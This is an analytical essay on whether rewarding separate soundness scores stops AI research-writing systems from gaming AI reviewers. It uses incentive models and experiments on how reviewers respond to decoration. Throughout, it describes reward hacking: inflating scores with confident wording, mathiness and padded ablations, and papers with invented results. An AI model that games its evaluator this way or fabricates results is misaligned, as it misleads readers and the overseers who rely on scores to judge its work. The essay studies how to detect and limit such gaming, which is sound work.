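# Separate soundness rewards and the gaming of presentation in AI-generated research

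## What a soundness score is and why one would reward it separately

A soundness score is a reviewer's rating of whether a research paper's methods are valid and its evidence supports its claims. The large machine-learning conferences ask reviewers for one, usually on a scale of 1 to 4. On the same form, reviewers typically also score the paper's presentation (how clear and well organized the writing is) and contribution (how important and original the work is), and give an overall rating that recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

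Conferences collect these scores to choose among submissions. Developers of AI systems that write research papers also use them to train those systems to write more papers like the ones that scored well. In training, the scores often come from an AI reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns a written review with scores. If only the overall rating counts, a system can raise it by polishing the paper without improving the research. Rewarding soundness separately may prevent this, or it may just lead the system to make papers look rigorous, with confident claims, formal notation, and long lists of ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part matters).

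### How a review score becomes a reward

When a model writes several papers and a reviewer scores them, the developer can use the scores for training or for selection. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make papers like the high scorers more likely. In selection, the developer keeps the best-scoring draft without changing the model. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used training in *CycleResearcher*. Of three papers their model wrote from the same reference list, it was trained to imitate the one with the highest average overall rating from simulated reviewers and to avoid the one with the lowest. *AppliedScientist* (2026) is closer to selection. Its system revises existing papers over several rounds of AI review, and its AI reviewer's average score was 5.37 for 30 original papers and 6.53 for the best revision of each.

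Under both procedures, the research affects the score only through a reviewer's reading of the paper. A score can therefore rise because the research improved or because the paper reads better. Presentation gaming is raising the score the second way without changing the research. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, describe the worry as changed judgments "without corresponding improvements in the underlying science". They also grant that clarity legitimately matters. A rewrite that makes a muddled methods section readable deserves a higher presentation score. It is less clear whether it deserves a higher soundness score, since a reviewer who could not follow the original may have marked it down for faults it did not have.

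### What the review forms ask for

Under the 2026 reviewer instructions of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. For soundness, they consider whether the claims are supported, the proofs are correct, the experiments are well designed, and the authors are honest about weaknesses. The instructions note that "Soundness is distinct from impact", so a modest paper can be entirely sound, and an exciting idea must still meet the same technical standard.

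Other conferences look for similar things under different labels. NeurIPS asks nearly the same questions under "quality", beginning with "Is the submission technically sound?" ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, tells reviewers to check whether a paper's results are correct and scientifically rigorous, and the three criteria on its form are soundness, presentation and contribution. In 2026, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, dropped the usual strengths-and-weaknesses section and asked for separate, justified judgments of soundness, significance and novelty.

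The overall rating pools all of these criteria into one number. At ICML, a paper can get a "reject" for technical flaws, weak evaluation, or writing so poor that readers can't make out its key claims. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each criterion, and they disagree. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) discusses this disagreement as commensuration bias and describes one attempt to settle it by rule. The organizers of the 2013 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 in at least one category and no 1s, though many reviewers ignored the instructions. Under that rule, a paper could qualify on clarity alone, even if it was below average on everything else.

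Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured how reviewers weigh criteria in practice by fitting the relation between criterion scores and overall rating in 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, which used an overall scale of 0 to 10 in steps of two. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the rating, with soundness second and presentation last. A weighted sum fitted the data worse than any of the more flexible models they tried, because the criteria interact. One more point on a criterion was associated with a rise of about 0.4 in the overall rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4.

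Although presentation ranks last, it is still associated with a paper's overall rating. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) uses 150,634 ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026 to compare reviewers of the same paper. With soundness, contribution and the reviewer's confidence held equal, an extra point of presentation went with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher in 2024 and 2025, roughly two-fifths of the figure for an extra point of contribution. These are associations within conference reviews, so they do not show how large the effect would be for any particular AI reviewer, but a system trying to get a higher overall rating would have a reason to work on its prose.

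### What it means for a paper to be sound

The forms describe soundness through lists of questions. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, needed something stricter in order to test whether AI reviewers notice bad reasoning, and they wrote a formal definition. It divides an empirical paper into a method, the results the method produced, the conclusions drawn from those results, and the findings that the paper offers to the world. Write F for the set of findings, C(f) for the conclusions beneath a finding f, and R(c) for the results beneath a conclusion c. Then:

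- The paper is sound only if every finding f in F is sound.
- A finding f is sound if and only if all the conclusions in C(f) are sound and jointly support f.
- A conclusion c is sound if and only if all the results in R(c) are sound and jointly support c.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced that result.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raised accuracy on two arithmetic benchmarks, concludes that the method helps with arithmetic, and then claims that it improves reasoning in general. Even if every number in the paper is right, this last finding is unsupported, because it would also require conclusions about other kinds of reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych call this over-claiming and identify it as a common way for a paper to be unsound.

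A careful reader can check the upper links of this chain from the paper alone. Judging the method takes background knowledge, and even an expert who reads only the text can tell only whether the results look plausible. Weng and colleagues had their model write papers with invented results to speed up training, and such a paper can satisfy every support relation above the bottom layer.

The definition also excludes everything a paper does to persuade its reader. Dycke and Gurevych make this distinction deliberately, writing that "soundness and convincingness are independent concepts of a paper". They mean that a paper can have either quality without the other. The two can still be correlated among real papers, and Li and colleagues point out that stronger papers often have more polished and confident writing. A hurried reviewer can therefore treat confidence as a rough sign of quality and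 often be right, but this becomes much less reliable once a training process starts adjusting the confidence to suit the reviewer.

### The case for a separate soundness reward

If a developer wants sound research but rewards the overall rating, most of the reward goes to other qualities. Kitch and Shah estimate that contribution accounts for nearly half of what predicts that rating. The interaction between criteria makes the problem worse, because an extra point of presentation raises the rating more when a paper already scores well on soundness and contribution. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) reports an extreme case from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the correlation between soundness scores and overall recommendations was 0.01. A system trained on recommendations like those would have learned almost nothing about soundness, although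 the sample included only reviews whose participants had opted in and may not represent the whole conference.

Scoring soundness separately makes it an explicit goal. If a paper claims more than its results support, its soundness score should fall, and neither an attractive topic nor graceful writing can make up for that.

It also gives the developer a dial. Let S, P and C now stand for the soundness, presentation and contribution scores. The reward can be

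reward = w₁S + w₂P + w₃C,

where the developer picks the weights and can set w₂ close to zero, perhaps keeping a little so that the papers stay readable. The AAAI organizers could not make their reviewers follow a rule for combining scores. A training program applies whatever weights it receives, exactly and every time, although somebody still has to choose them well.

The last advantage of separate scores is that they help diagnose what improved. In *AppliedScientist*, the average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, but we can't tell from the average alone whether the science or the writing got better. The paper argues that the gains are real because a second AI reviewer's scores rose in the same way. This rules out overfitting to the quirks of one reviewer, but not a taste in prose that both reviewers share. Separate scores would at least show whether only presentation had risen, and they need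 not take extra work to produce. The AI reviewer in *CycleResearcher* already gave all three, but only the overall rating was used in the reward.

### The objection

All of this assumes that the soundness score measures soundness. But the person or model giving that score has read the same assured abstract and tidy tables as whoever scores presentation, and is usually the same reviewer in the same sitting. *Certification under Cheap Generation* warns that one reviewer's overall impression can drive all the scores together, in which case the three scores on the form reflect something closer to one judgment.

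Setting w₂ to zero then stops rewarding polish that reviewers record as presentation, but not polish that raises S. There is some reason to think this effect on S is large. When Li and colleagues changed how papers framed their evidence and novelty, AI reviewers' soundness and contribution scores shifted more than their presentation scores did. In that case, a developer who responded to gaming by cutting the presentation weight would be cutting the term that the gaming had affected least.

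A soundness reward may still be useful despite this objection, because an imperfect measure can be better than a guess. How much the objection matters depends on how strongly the score responds to real soundness compared with the appearance of soundness, and on which of the two is easier for a system to change.

### Three possible outcomes

If a developer switches from rewarding the overall rating to rewarding soundness and the soundness score rises, the gaming may have stopped and the score may have risen because the research became sounder. Another possibility is displacement, where the gaming has moved and papers score higher because they look more rigorous, though the research is no better. Or real soundness and its appearance may both have increased, and the score reflects some of each.

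| Outcome | Soundness score | Real soundness, checked independently | Appearance of rigor beyond what the claims need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming removed | Rises | Rises in step with the score | Does not rise |
| Displacement | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Mixture | Rises | Rises, but by less than the score suggests | Rises |

The first column is the same in every row, so a rising soundness score does not show which outcome occurred. Finding out requires a measurement of real soundness that does not depend on how the paper reads. Somebody has to rerun the code, inspect the data, and trace each finding back through its conclusions to its results, ideally without knowing which reward produced the paper. The comparison group should be papers from the same starting model after training on the overall rating, because otherwise any improvement might come from more training of any kind.

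Two easier tests give partial answers. The first is a content-preserving rewrite, which changes a paper's wording or emphasis but keeps its methods, data and results. If an editor puts the trained system's papers into plain, cautious prose and most of the gain in soundness score disappears, the gain came mostly from the wording. The second is a planted flaw, an error that a researcher adds to a paper to test whether reviewers notice it. If a reviewer's soundness score barely changes when the flaw leaves the claims unsupported, that reviewer's scores are poor evidence of any improvement.

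Noise complicates both tests. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled the overall ratings for ICLR 2027 and estimated that two underlying readings of the same paper correlate at only 0.19. AI reviewers may be more consistent, but a developer who keeps the best-scoring of many drafts is still selecting partly for luck. The developer should therefore have new reviewers score the chosen draft before counting the higher score as an improvement of any kind.

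Extra experiments are harder to classify than wording, because a rewrite test leaves them in place and an additional ablation can be honest work or decoration. Dycke and Gurevych's definition helps because C(f) and R(c) contain only what is necessary to support the claim above them. If a conclusion needs an ablation, that ablation belongs to R(c), and a paper that makes the claim without it is unsound. If no conclusion needs it, the ablation makes the paper longer and more thorough-looking without changing its soundness. Counting ablations would score both kinds alike, so for each ablation an auditor has to check whether any claim would lack support without it.

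## When a second reward shifts effort and when it improves the work

Whether a soundness reward leads to sounder research depends on the easiest way to raise the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured results makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts effort toward those results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

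How strongly the employer should reward the measured task depends on what the reward does to the unmeasured one. If the worker does some of both and doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best reward per unit of the measured task reduces to

reward rate = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other (the cost of doing a little more of it), and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task's marginal cost rises as the worker does more of it. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes that compete for the worker's attention, and the employer should reward the measured one less. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, so doing one makes the other easier, and the employer should reward the measured one more.

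Suppose a reviewer can see only how rigorous a paper looks, and looking rigorous has no value in itself (B₁ = 0). The best reward for looking rigorous is then negative if looking rigorous and being rigorous are substitutes, and positive if they are complements. A real soundness score presumably responds to both appearance and actual rigor, so it should work better than a score based on appearance alone.

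Sometimes it is better to offer no bonus at all. In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it as the homeowner asks. Because the builder has no preference between the two tasks, any bonus for punctuality shifts all of the builder's effort to meeting the schedule. A language model that has learned reasonable research habits from human papers may be in a similar position, and a bonus for looking rigorous could leave it with worse habits than no bonus.

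### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI-written papers. Let r be the amount of real rigor in a paper, a the appearance of rigor and p the polish. The presentation score is just p. The soundness score is

S = 0.6r + 0.4a + 0.2p.

The reviewer's rating of the methods depends most on real rigor, less on apparent rigor, and slightly on the quality of the prose. The effort required is 2r² for real rigor, a²/2 for apparent rigor and p²/2 for prose, so real rigor takes four times as much effort as the same amount of either of the others. In practice, effort would include computing time. In training, it would also reflect how rarely the system produces papers with a given feature, because an algorithm can't reinforce a feature that never appears.

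The developer puts weight w on soundness and 1 − w on presentation, leaving contribution aside. Training then pushes the system toward the values of r, a and p that maximize

w(0.6r + 0.4a + 0.2p) + (1 − w)p − 2r² − a²/2 − p²/2.

At the maximum, the reward for a little more of each activity equals its marginal cost:

- For real rigor, 0.6w = 4r, so r = 0.15w.
- For appearance, 0.4w = a.
- For polish, 0.2w + 1 − w = p, so p = 1 − 0.8w.

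| Weight on soundness (w) | Real rigor (r) | Appearance (a) | Polish (p) | Soundness score | Share of score from real rigor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.245 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 31% |

Moving the weight to soundness does much of what the developer hoped, cutting polish by four-fifths and raising real rigor from zero. But appearance rises more, and at w = 1 only 0.09 of the 0.29 points come from real rigor. The change therefore improves the work somewhat but also shifts some of the gaming.

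The soundness score rises by 0.09 points. Real rigor adds 0.09, appearance adds 0.16, and the loss of polish takes away 0.16. Because the last two cancel, a developer looking only at the total might think the whole gain was genuine. With slightly different numbers, they wouldn't cancel.

The developer can't fix the balance by adjusting w. Write s for the soundness score's sensitivity to an activity, and write each cost as c/2 times the square of the amount, so that c is 4 for real rigor and 1 for appearance. Then

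a/r = (w·s_a/c_a) ÷ (w·s_r/c_r) = (s_a/s_r) × (c_r/c_a) = (0.4/0.6) × 4 ≈ 2.7.

At any positive weight w, the system produces about 2.7 units of appearance for each unit of real rigor, so a stronger soundness reward increases both in the same proportion. If appearance is harmless, the reward is still worthwhile. But if false appearances mislead readers, and a unit of appearance does more than 0.375 times as much harm as a unit of real rigor does good, the harm outweighs the gain in rigor at every positive weight.

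A better reviewer does change the balance. If the reviewer's sensitivity to appearance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, appearance falls to 0.1 at w = 1 and contributes only 0.01 points. Real rigor then accounts for 0.09 of 0.14 points, or 64%. However, r is still 0.15. The developer would see the soundness score drop by half after switching to the more careful reviewer, although the research was as rigorous as before. The score is now a better guide to rigor, but the system has no new reason to do better research.

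To get more rigor, the developer has to make the score respond more to real rigor or make real rigor easier to produce. Making it half as hard to produce doubles r to 0.30 and raises its share of the original reviewer's score to 47%. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting competing activities when work is hard to assess. A limit on appendix length or a fixed format for reporting experiments would do this by making the appearance of rigor harder to produce. If appearance were as hard to produce as real rigor, the real share would be 53%, though r would again stay at 0.15.

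### A fixed budget

The result changes a lot if the system has a fixed amount of effort for each paper and every unit of an activity takes the same effort, however much has already been done. Suppose a unit of real rigor takes 4 units of effort, and a unit of appearance or polish takes 1. One unit of effort then earns 0.15w through real rigor, 0.4w through appearance and 1 − 0.8w through polish. Below w = 5/6, polish earns the most and gets all of the effort. Above 5/6, appearance gets all of it. Real rigor always earns less than appearance, so it never gets any effort. Raising w past 5/6 therefore only displaces effort from polish to appearance. With one unit of effort per paper, the soundness score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the experiments don't improve.

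A more elaborate way of combining the two scores wouldn't help. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied when an evaluator who sees only scores can get someone to put effort into a chosen activity. They proved that if less than one unit of effort on other activities can replace a unit on the chosen one, the chosen activity gets no effort under any rule in which higher scores bring higher rewards. Here, a unit of effort on real rigor adds 0.15 to the soundness score, and 0.375 units on appearance add the same. Rigor would therefore get no effort whether the scores were multiplied together or added with any weights.

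Under a fixed budget, even the more careful reviewer doesn't shift effort to rigorous work. With a sensitivity to appearance of 0.1, the appearance of rigor is no longer an easy substitute for real rigor, but polish is. Polish adds 0.2 to the soundness score per unit of effort, so 0.75 units of polish raise the score as much as one unit of rigorous work. All of the effort therefore goes into polish at every weight, including w = 1, where the presentation score doesn't count.

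The two versions of the model differ so much because of how the cost of effort grows. When costs are quadratic, the first bit of any activity has almost no cost, so the system puts some effort into anything that raises the score. The cost of each additional unit rises as the system does more of an activity, which makes the other activities worth doing too. When the cost per unit is constant, the tenth unit of appearance adds as much to the score for its cost as the first, so the system never has a reason to switch.

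Diminishing returns don't necessarily spread the effort out either. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for them, but in their model the returns diminish for everything that feeds a given score. If it is harder to move a reviewer from a 3 to a 4 than from a 2 to a 3, it is harder through real rigor as well as through appearance, and appearance still takes less effort. Effort spreads out only if appearance stops working after a while, perhaps because reviewers aren't impressed by a fifth table of ablations.

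Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI reward models. They similarly find that a system puts some effort into every quality if the first bit of effort on each is productive enough. Otherwise, it may abandon some qualities entirely.

Researchers who study how people respond to scoring rules use both kinds of cost. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes quadratic costs, while *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's costs as linear and allows for a wider range of shapes. These modeling choices aren't evidence of which shape fits AI-written papers. My guess is a mixture of the two, since a system with a fixed computing allowance has a budget, but its tricks probably lose effectiveness at different rates.

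### Adding a score that is harder to fake

Kleinberg and Raghavan also give a more hopeful example, in which a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both grades. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating and copying each raise one grade faster than studying does. But matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying. If the teacher balances the two grades suitably, a student does best by only studying.

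Separate soundness and presentation scores don't have this structure in the fixed-budget model, because real rigor raises only one of them. Pairing soundness with a replication score could provide it. Suppose someone reruns each paper's code and gives a score equal to r, which neither appearance nor polish can raise. If the developer puts weight u on this score and 1 − u on soundness, a unit of effort earns 0.25u + 0.15(1 − u) when spent on real rigor and 0.4(1 − u) when spent on appearance. Real rigor earns more once u is above one half.

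The replication check can be useful even if a system can cheat on it. Suppose a unit of effort spent faking a successful replication adds 0.4 to the replication score, and a unit of honest work adds 0.25. To match the scores from one unit of rigorous effort, the system would need 0.375 units of effort on appearance for the soundness score and 0.625 units on faking for the replication score. These total exactly one unit, so cheating saves no effort, and some pair of weights on the two scores makes honest work at least as good as the alternatives. If a unit of faking added more than 0.4, no pair of weights would do this.

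Wang and Huang point out that a single reward number lets a system optimize in only one direction, no matter how complicated the evaluator is. This is less of a problem for combined scores, because Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that if any rule of the kind they consider can encourage the right effort, a weighted sum can too. So the developer loses nothing by adding scores together, as long as at least one of them is hard to raise without doing the research.

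### When looking rigorous takes real work

The analysis so far has assumed that the effort needed to look rigorous does not depend on how rigorous the research is. That is reasonable for confident wording, but less so for ablations. An honest ablation table requires running the experiments, and a system that has built a clean experimental setup can produce more tables with little extra effort, so in this case real rigor and its appearance are complements.

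A system may also have to choose between presentation and soundness. If it spends time on unnecessary formal notation, it has less time to check the data. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies what developers gain by combining the outputs of several AI models. It compares how different features of those outputs constrain each other to these interactions between tasks.

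To include this in the quadratic model, add a term k × r × a to the cost, where k is the C₁₂ of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. If only soundness counts, the optimal amount of real rigor is as follows:

| Relation between real rigor and appearance | r when sensitivity to appearance is 0.4 | r when it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 1) | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
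| Complements (k = −1) | 0.33 | 0.23 |

When the two are substitutes, real rigor more than doubles if the reviewer is harder to impress. When they are complements, the same change reduces real rigor by about a third, because the system loses one of its incentives to run experiments. The score still becomes a better guide, as the share of it that comes from real rigor rises from 38% to 66%. A developer could therefore end up with a more trustworthy score but less rigorous research, and would need to decide which matters more.

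Wang and Huang argue more generally that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one if the same work produces both. This weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the two qualities always move together. For research papers, this link depends on honesty. If a system can invent the numbers in an ablation table, it can produce the table without running any experiments, and the link disappears. *CycleResearcher*'s model wrote papers with invented results, so this is a realistic possibility unless somebody checks that the experiments took place.

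A second assumption is that the system has no reason for rigor except the score. But a system trained on human papers presumably starts with some good habits. Wang and Huang include a parameter for how much behavior follows the evaluation rather than goals the system has already absorbed, and they suggest estimating it by comparing behavior with and without evaluation. In the illustrative model, suppose that these habits act like an extra benefit of 0.3 per unit of real rigor. Then r is 0.075 even at w = 0, when appearance is zero, and rises to 0.225 at w = 1. The ratio of appearance to rigor, which was constant before, now rises from 0 to about 1.8. The soundness reward still increases rigor, but it also makes the papers more misleading about how rigorous they are.

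### Choosing among finished papers

Unlike a developer training a system, a conference choosing among submissions needs to tell which papers are good when some writers are better at gaming than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes agents with two traits: a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can raise the visible result. As the stakes increase, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

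Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a decision-maker should do about it. In their model,

score = quality + m × β × gaming ability,

where m is how easy the score is to manipulate and β is how strongly the decision depends on the score. Gaming here is pure waste, with no improvement in quality. If m is 1 and the two traits are unrelated and equally variable, quality explains 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores. That is 80% when β is 0.5 but only 50% when β is 1.

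In this example, a decision-maker who ignored gaming would set β to 1, and one who kept re-estimating it as people adapted would settle at about 0.68. Decisions are most accurate when β is about 0.59, but sticking to that value takes discipline because the resulting data would seem to justify 0.74. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the approach to several measures, each with its own potential for gaming, and finds that under certain conditions the decision-maker should give every measure less weight than the data would seem to justify.

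This loss of information comes from differences in gaming ability. If every paper gained the same amount from gaming, the ranking would not change. Drafts from one trained system might therefore remain comparable with each other, even if they all looked more rigorous than they were. Comparisons between systems might become less reliable. Holding back also works only by weakening the incentive to game. Once the drafts exist, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring draft will pick the same one whatever β is.

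The ability to game a test may be informative, though. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test when it was used either to assess their schools or to decide admission to top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students widened when admission was at stake, which is consistent with richer students preparing more. But the scores also better predicted how students did in college.

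Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their advice can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability itself. For papers, this would require skill at looking rigorous to correlate with skill at research, and training a system to look rigorous can break that correlation.

### What has to be measured

To predict the effect of a soundness reward, a developer needs to know how much the score responds to real rigor, how much it responds to appearance and polish, and what each of them costs. In the quadratic model with independent costs, the share of the score that comes from real rigor when only soundness counts is

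(s_r²/c_r) ÷ (s_r²/c_r + s_a²/c_a + s_p²/c_p).

Sensitivity is squared because it affects both how much of an activity the system does and how many points each unit earns. The formula also doesn't depend on the choice of units, as long as the sensitivity and cost for each activity use the same one, so nobody has to decide how many ablations equal one correct proof.

In this version, gaming disappears only if the score doesn't depend on appearance and polish, or if they take too much effort. Pure displacement occurs only if the score doesn't depend on real rigor, or if real rigor takes too much effort. Otherwise, the result is a mixture. If instead each activity takes a constant amount of effort per unit and total effort is fixed, all of it goes to the activity that raises the score most per unit of effort. The soundness reward then removes the gaming if that activity is real rigor, moves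 it to appearance if that activity is appearance, and leaves it unchanged if that activity is still polish.

Wang and Huang propose measuring an AI evaluator's sensitivities directly, with gradients if the developer has access to the model's internals and with experiments on its inputs otherwise. For papers, a developer can measure the evaluator's response to appearance and polish by rewriting a paper without changing its content, and its response to real rigor by planting flaws. The effort each kind of improvement takes is harder to measure. A developer can record the computing time for an extra experiment and for a rewritten abstract, but the effort that matters in training also depends on what is easy for the system to learn.

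These measurements apply only to papers similar to those used to make them. A reviewer who is rarely fooled by human papers may respond differently to papers that training has pushed toward heavy formalism. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will start producing work that is harder to evaluate, rather than just shifting effort toward what the evaluator rewards. Dense notation, for example, could hide errors from a soundness reviewer, which would lower s_r while a was rising. The developer would therefore have to repeat the measurements on the trained system's own papers, because the original sensitivities could make the reward look safer than it is.

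## Whether human judges of rigor are swayed by its appearance

Developers often check an AI reviewer by how closely its scores match human ones, so the AI is likely to share human reviewers' weaknesses. Experiments on people bear on both of the sensitivities in the illustrative model. In some, researchers added decoration to a text and checked whether ratings rose, and in others they planted errors in a paper and counted how many the reviewers found.

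Machine-learning researchers complained about the appearance of rigor well before language models could write papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt used the word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses or confuses readers without making an idea clearer. They criticized theorems that are added to experimental papers for authority but don't support the main claim. They pointed to the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. It includes a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, but people mostly use Adam on non-convex ones, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticized papers that left out ablations, so they did not object to extra technical material as such. But they argued from examples and did not test whether reviewers give mathy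 papers higher scores.

### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a similar question outside machine learning. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that equations impressed people there too easily.

Eriksson used Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, to recruit 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, and paid them $0.50 each. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

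Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100. Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. Half the participants saw the equation in the foraging abstract and half saw it in the other, so a general preference for one topic would cancel out.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
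|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is a bit less than a quarter of a standard deviation. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology resisted the effect. The spread of their ratings gives a 95% confidence interval for their gain of about −6 to +3 points, so a boost as large as the one in the humanities is unlikely. There were too few medical graduates to say much about them. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

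The mathematically trained group did not give higher ratings for the equation, but they did not clearly give lower ones either. An author who added nonsense would have gained points from some readers and lost almost none from the rest. Training a system on such ratings would therefore reward it for adding the equation, even if most of its reviewers recognized it as nonsense.

Most machine-learning reviewers have the kind of training that protected people in Eriksson's experiment, which is some reassurance. But Eriksson's equation was easy to dismiss because it had nothing to do with the abstract. The theorems that Lipton and Steinhardt criticize are about the algorithm in the paper and may be correct line by line. To see that such a theorem adds nothing, a reviewer has to work out which claim it supports, and that takes more than mathematical skill. Eriksson's participants also saw only abstracts,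 and 88% had a master's degree rather than a PhD. They rated the overall quality of the research, so the experiment can't show whether a separate question about soundness would have made them more careful.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Eriksson compared these results with a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study and repeats it with new participants.

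One of the findings to explain was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the finding. Weisberg and colleagues then made a second version of each by adding a mention of brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry that explained nothing further. This design measures both how people respond to substance, by comparing good explanations with bad ones, and how they respond to appearance, by comparing versions with and without the neuroscience.

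In the original study, 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, so a semester of coursework was apparently not enough to prevent the effect. It didn't make bad explanations more satisfying to the experts, and it made them like good explanations less.

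Väth and colleagues planned for 1,000 participants in their preregistered online replication but got 430, who spanned six levels of expertise and gave 1,624 ratings. Again, the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. By the coefficients they report, the boost disappears between a degree in natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field.

The response to substance was less encouraging. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. In this sample, experts were better than novices at ignoring decoration but not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. As in the quadratic model, ignoring decoration would make experts' scores a better guide to rigor but would not by itself encourage more rigor.

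Other evidence on expertise is more favorable. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) covers 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times the one in their own data. The choice of examples may partly explain the difference, because ratings in the replication varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations.

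Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which shows that decorative neuroscience has a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. Results varied considerably between experiments. The effect is stronger when people rate their satisfaction or understanding than when they rate how convincing something is, and a soundness score is probably closer to a rating of how convincing something is.

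Related effects have replicated less well. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the original data on whether brain images make an article more persuasive with ten experiments of their own, and concluded that the images have little or no effect. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried three times to reproduce a similar effect, in which explanations are more satisfying when they include irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. They failed each time, even with some of the original materials, and suggest that the effect may be changing over time.

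Decoration can sway people who lack the relevant training, but usually not by much, and not every kind works. None of this evidence tests extra ablations directly. The closest evidence is about length. Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone did not account for the appeal of the neuroscience. This is a weak reason to think that the bulk of extra tables would not impress readers, though tables of results, unlike longer sentences, also look like evidence.

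### How many planted errors reviewers find

The participants in those experiments were mostly not peer reviewers. Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number. But reviewers who did not know the authors' identities were less likely to recommend rejection.

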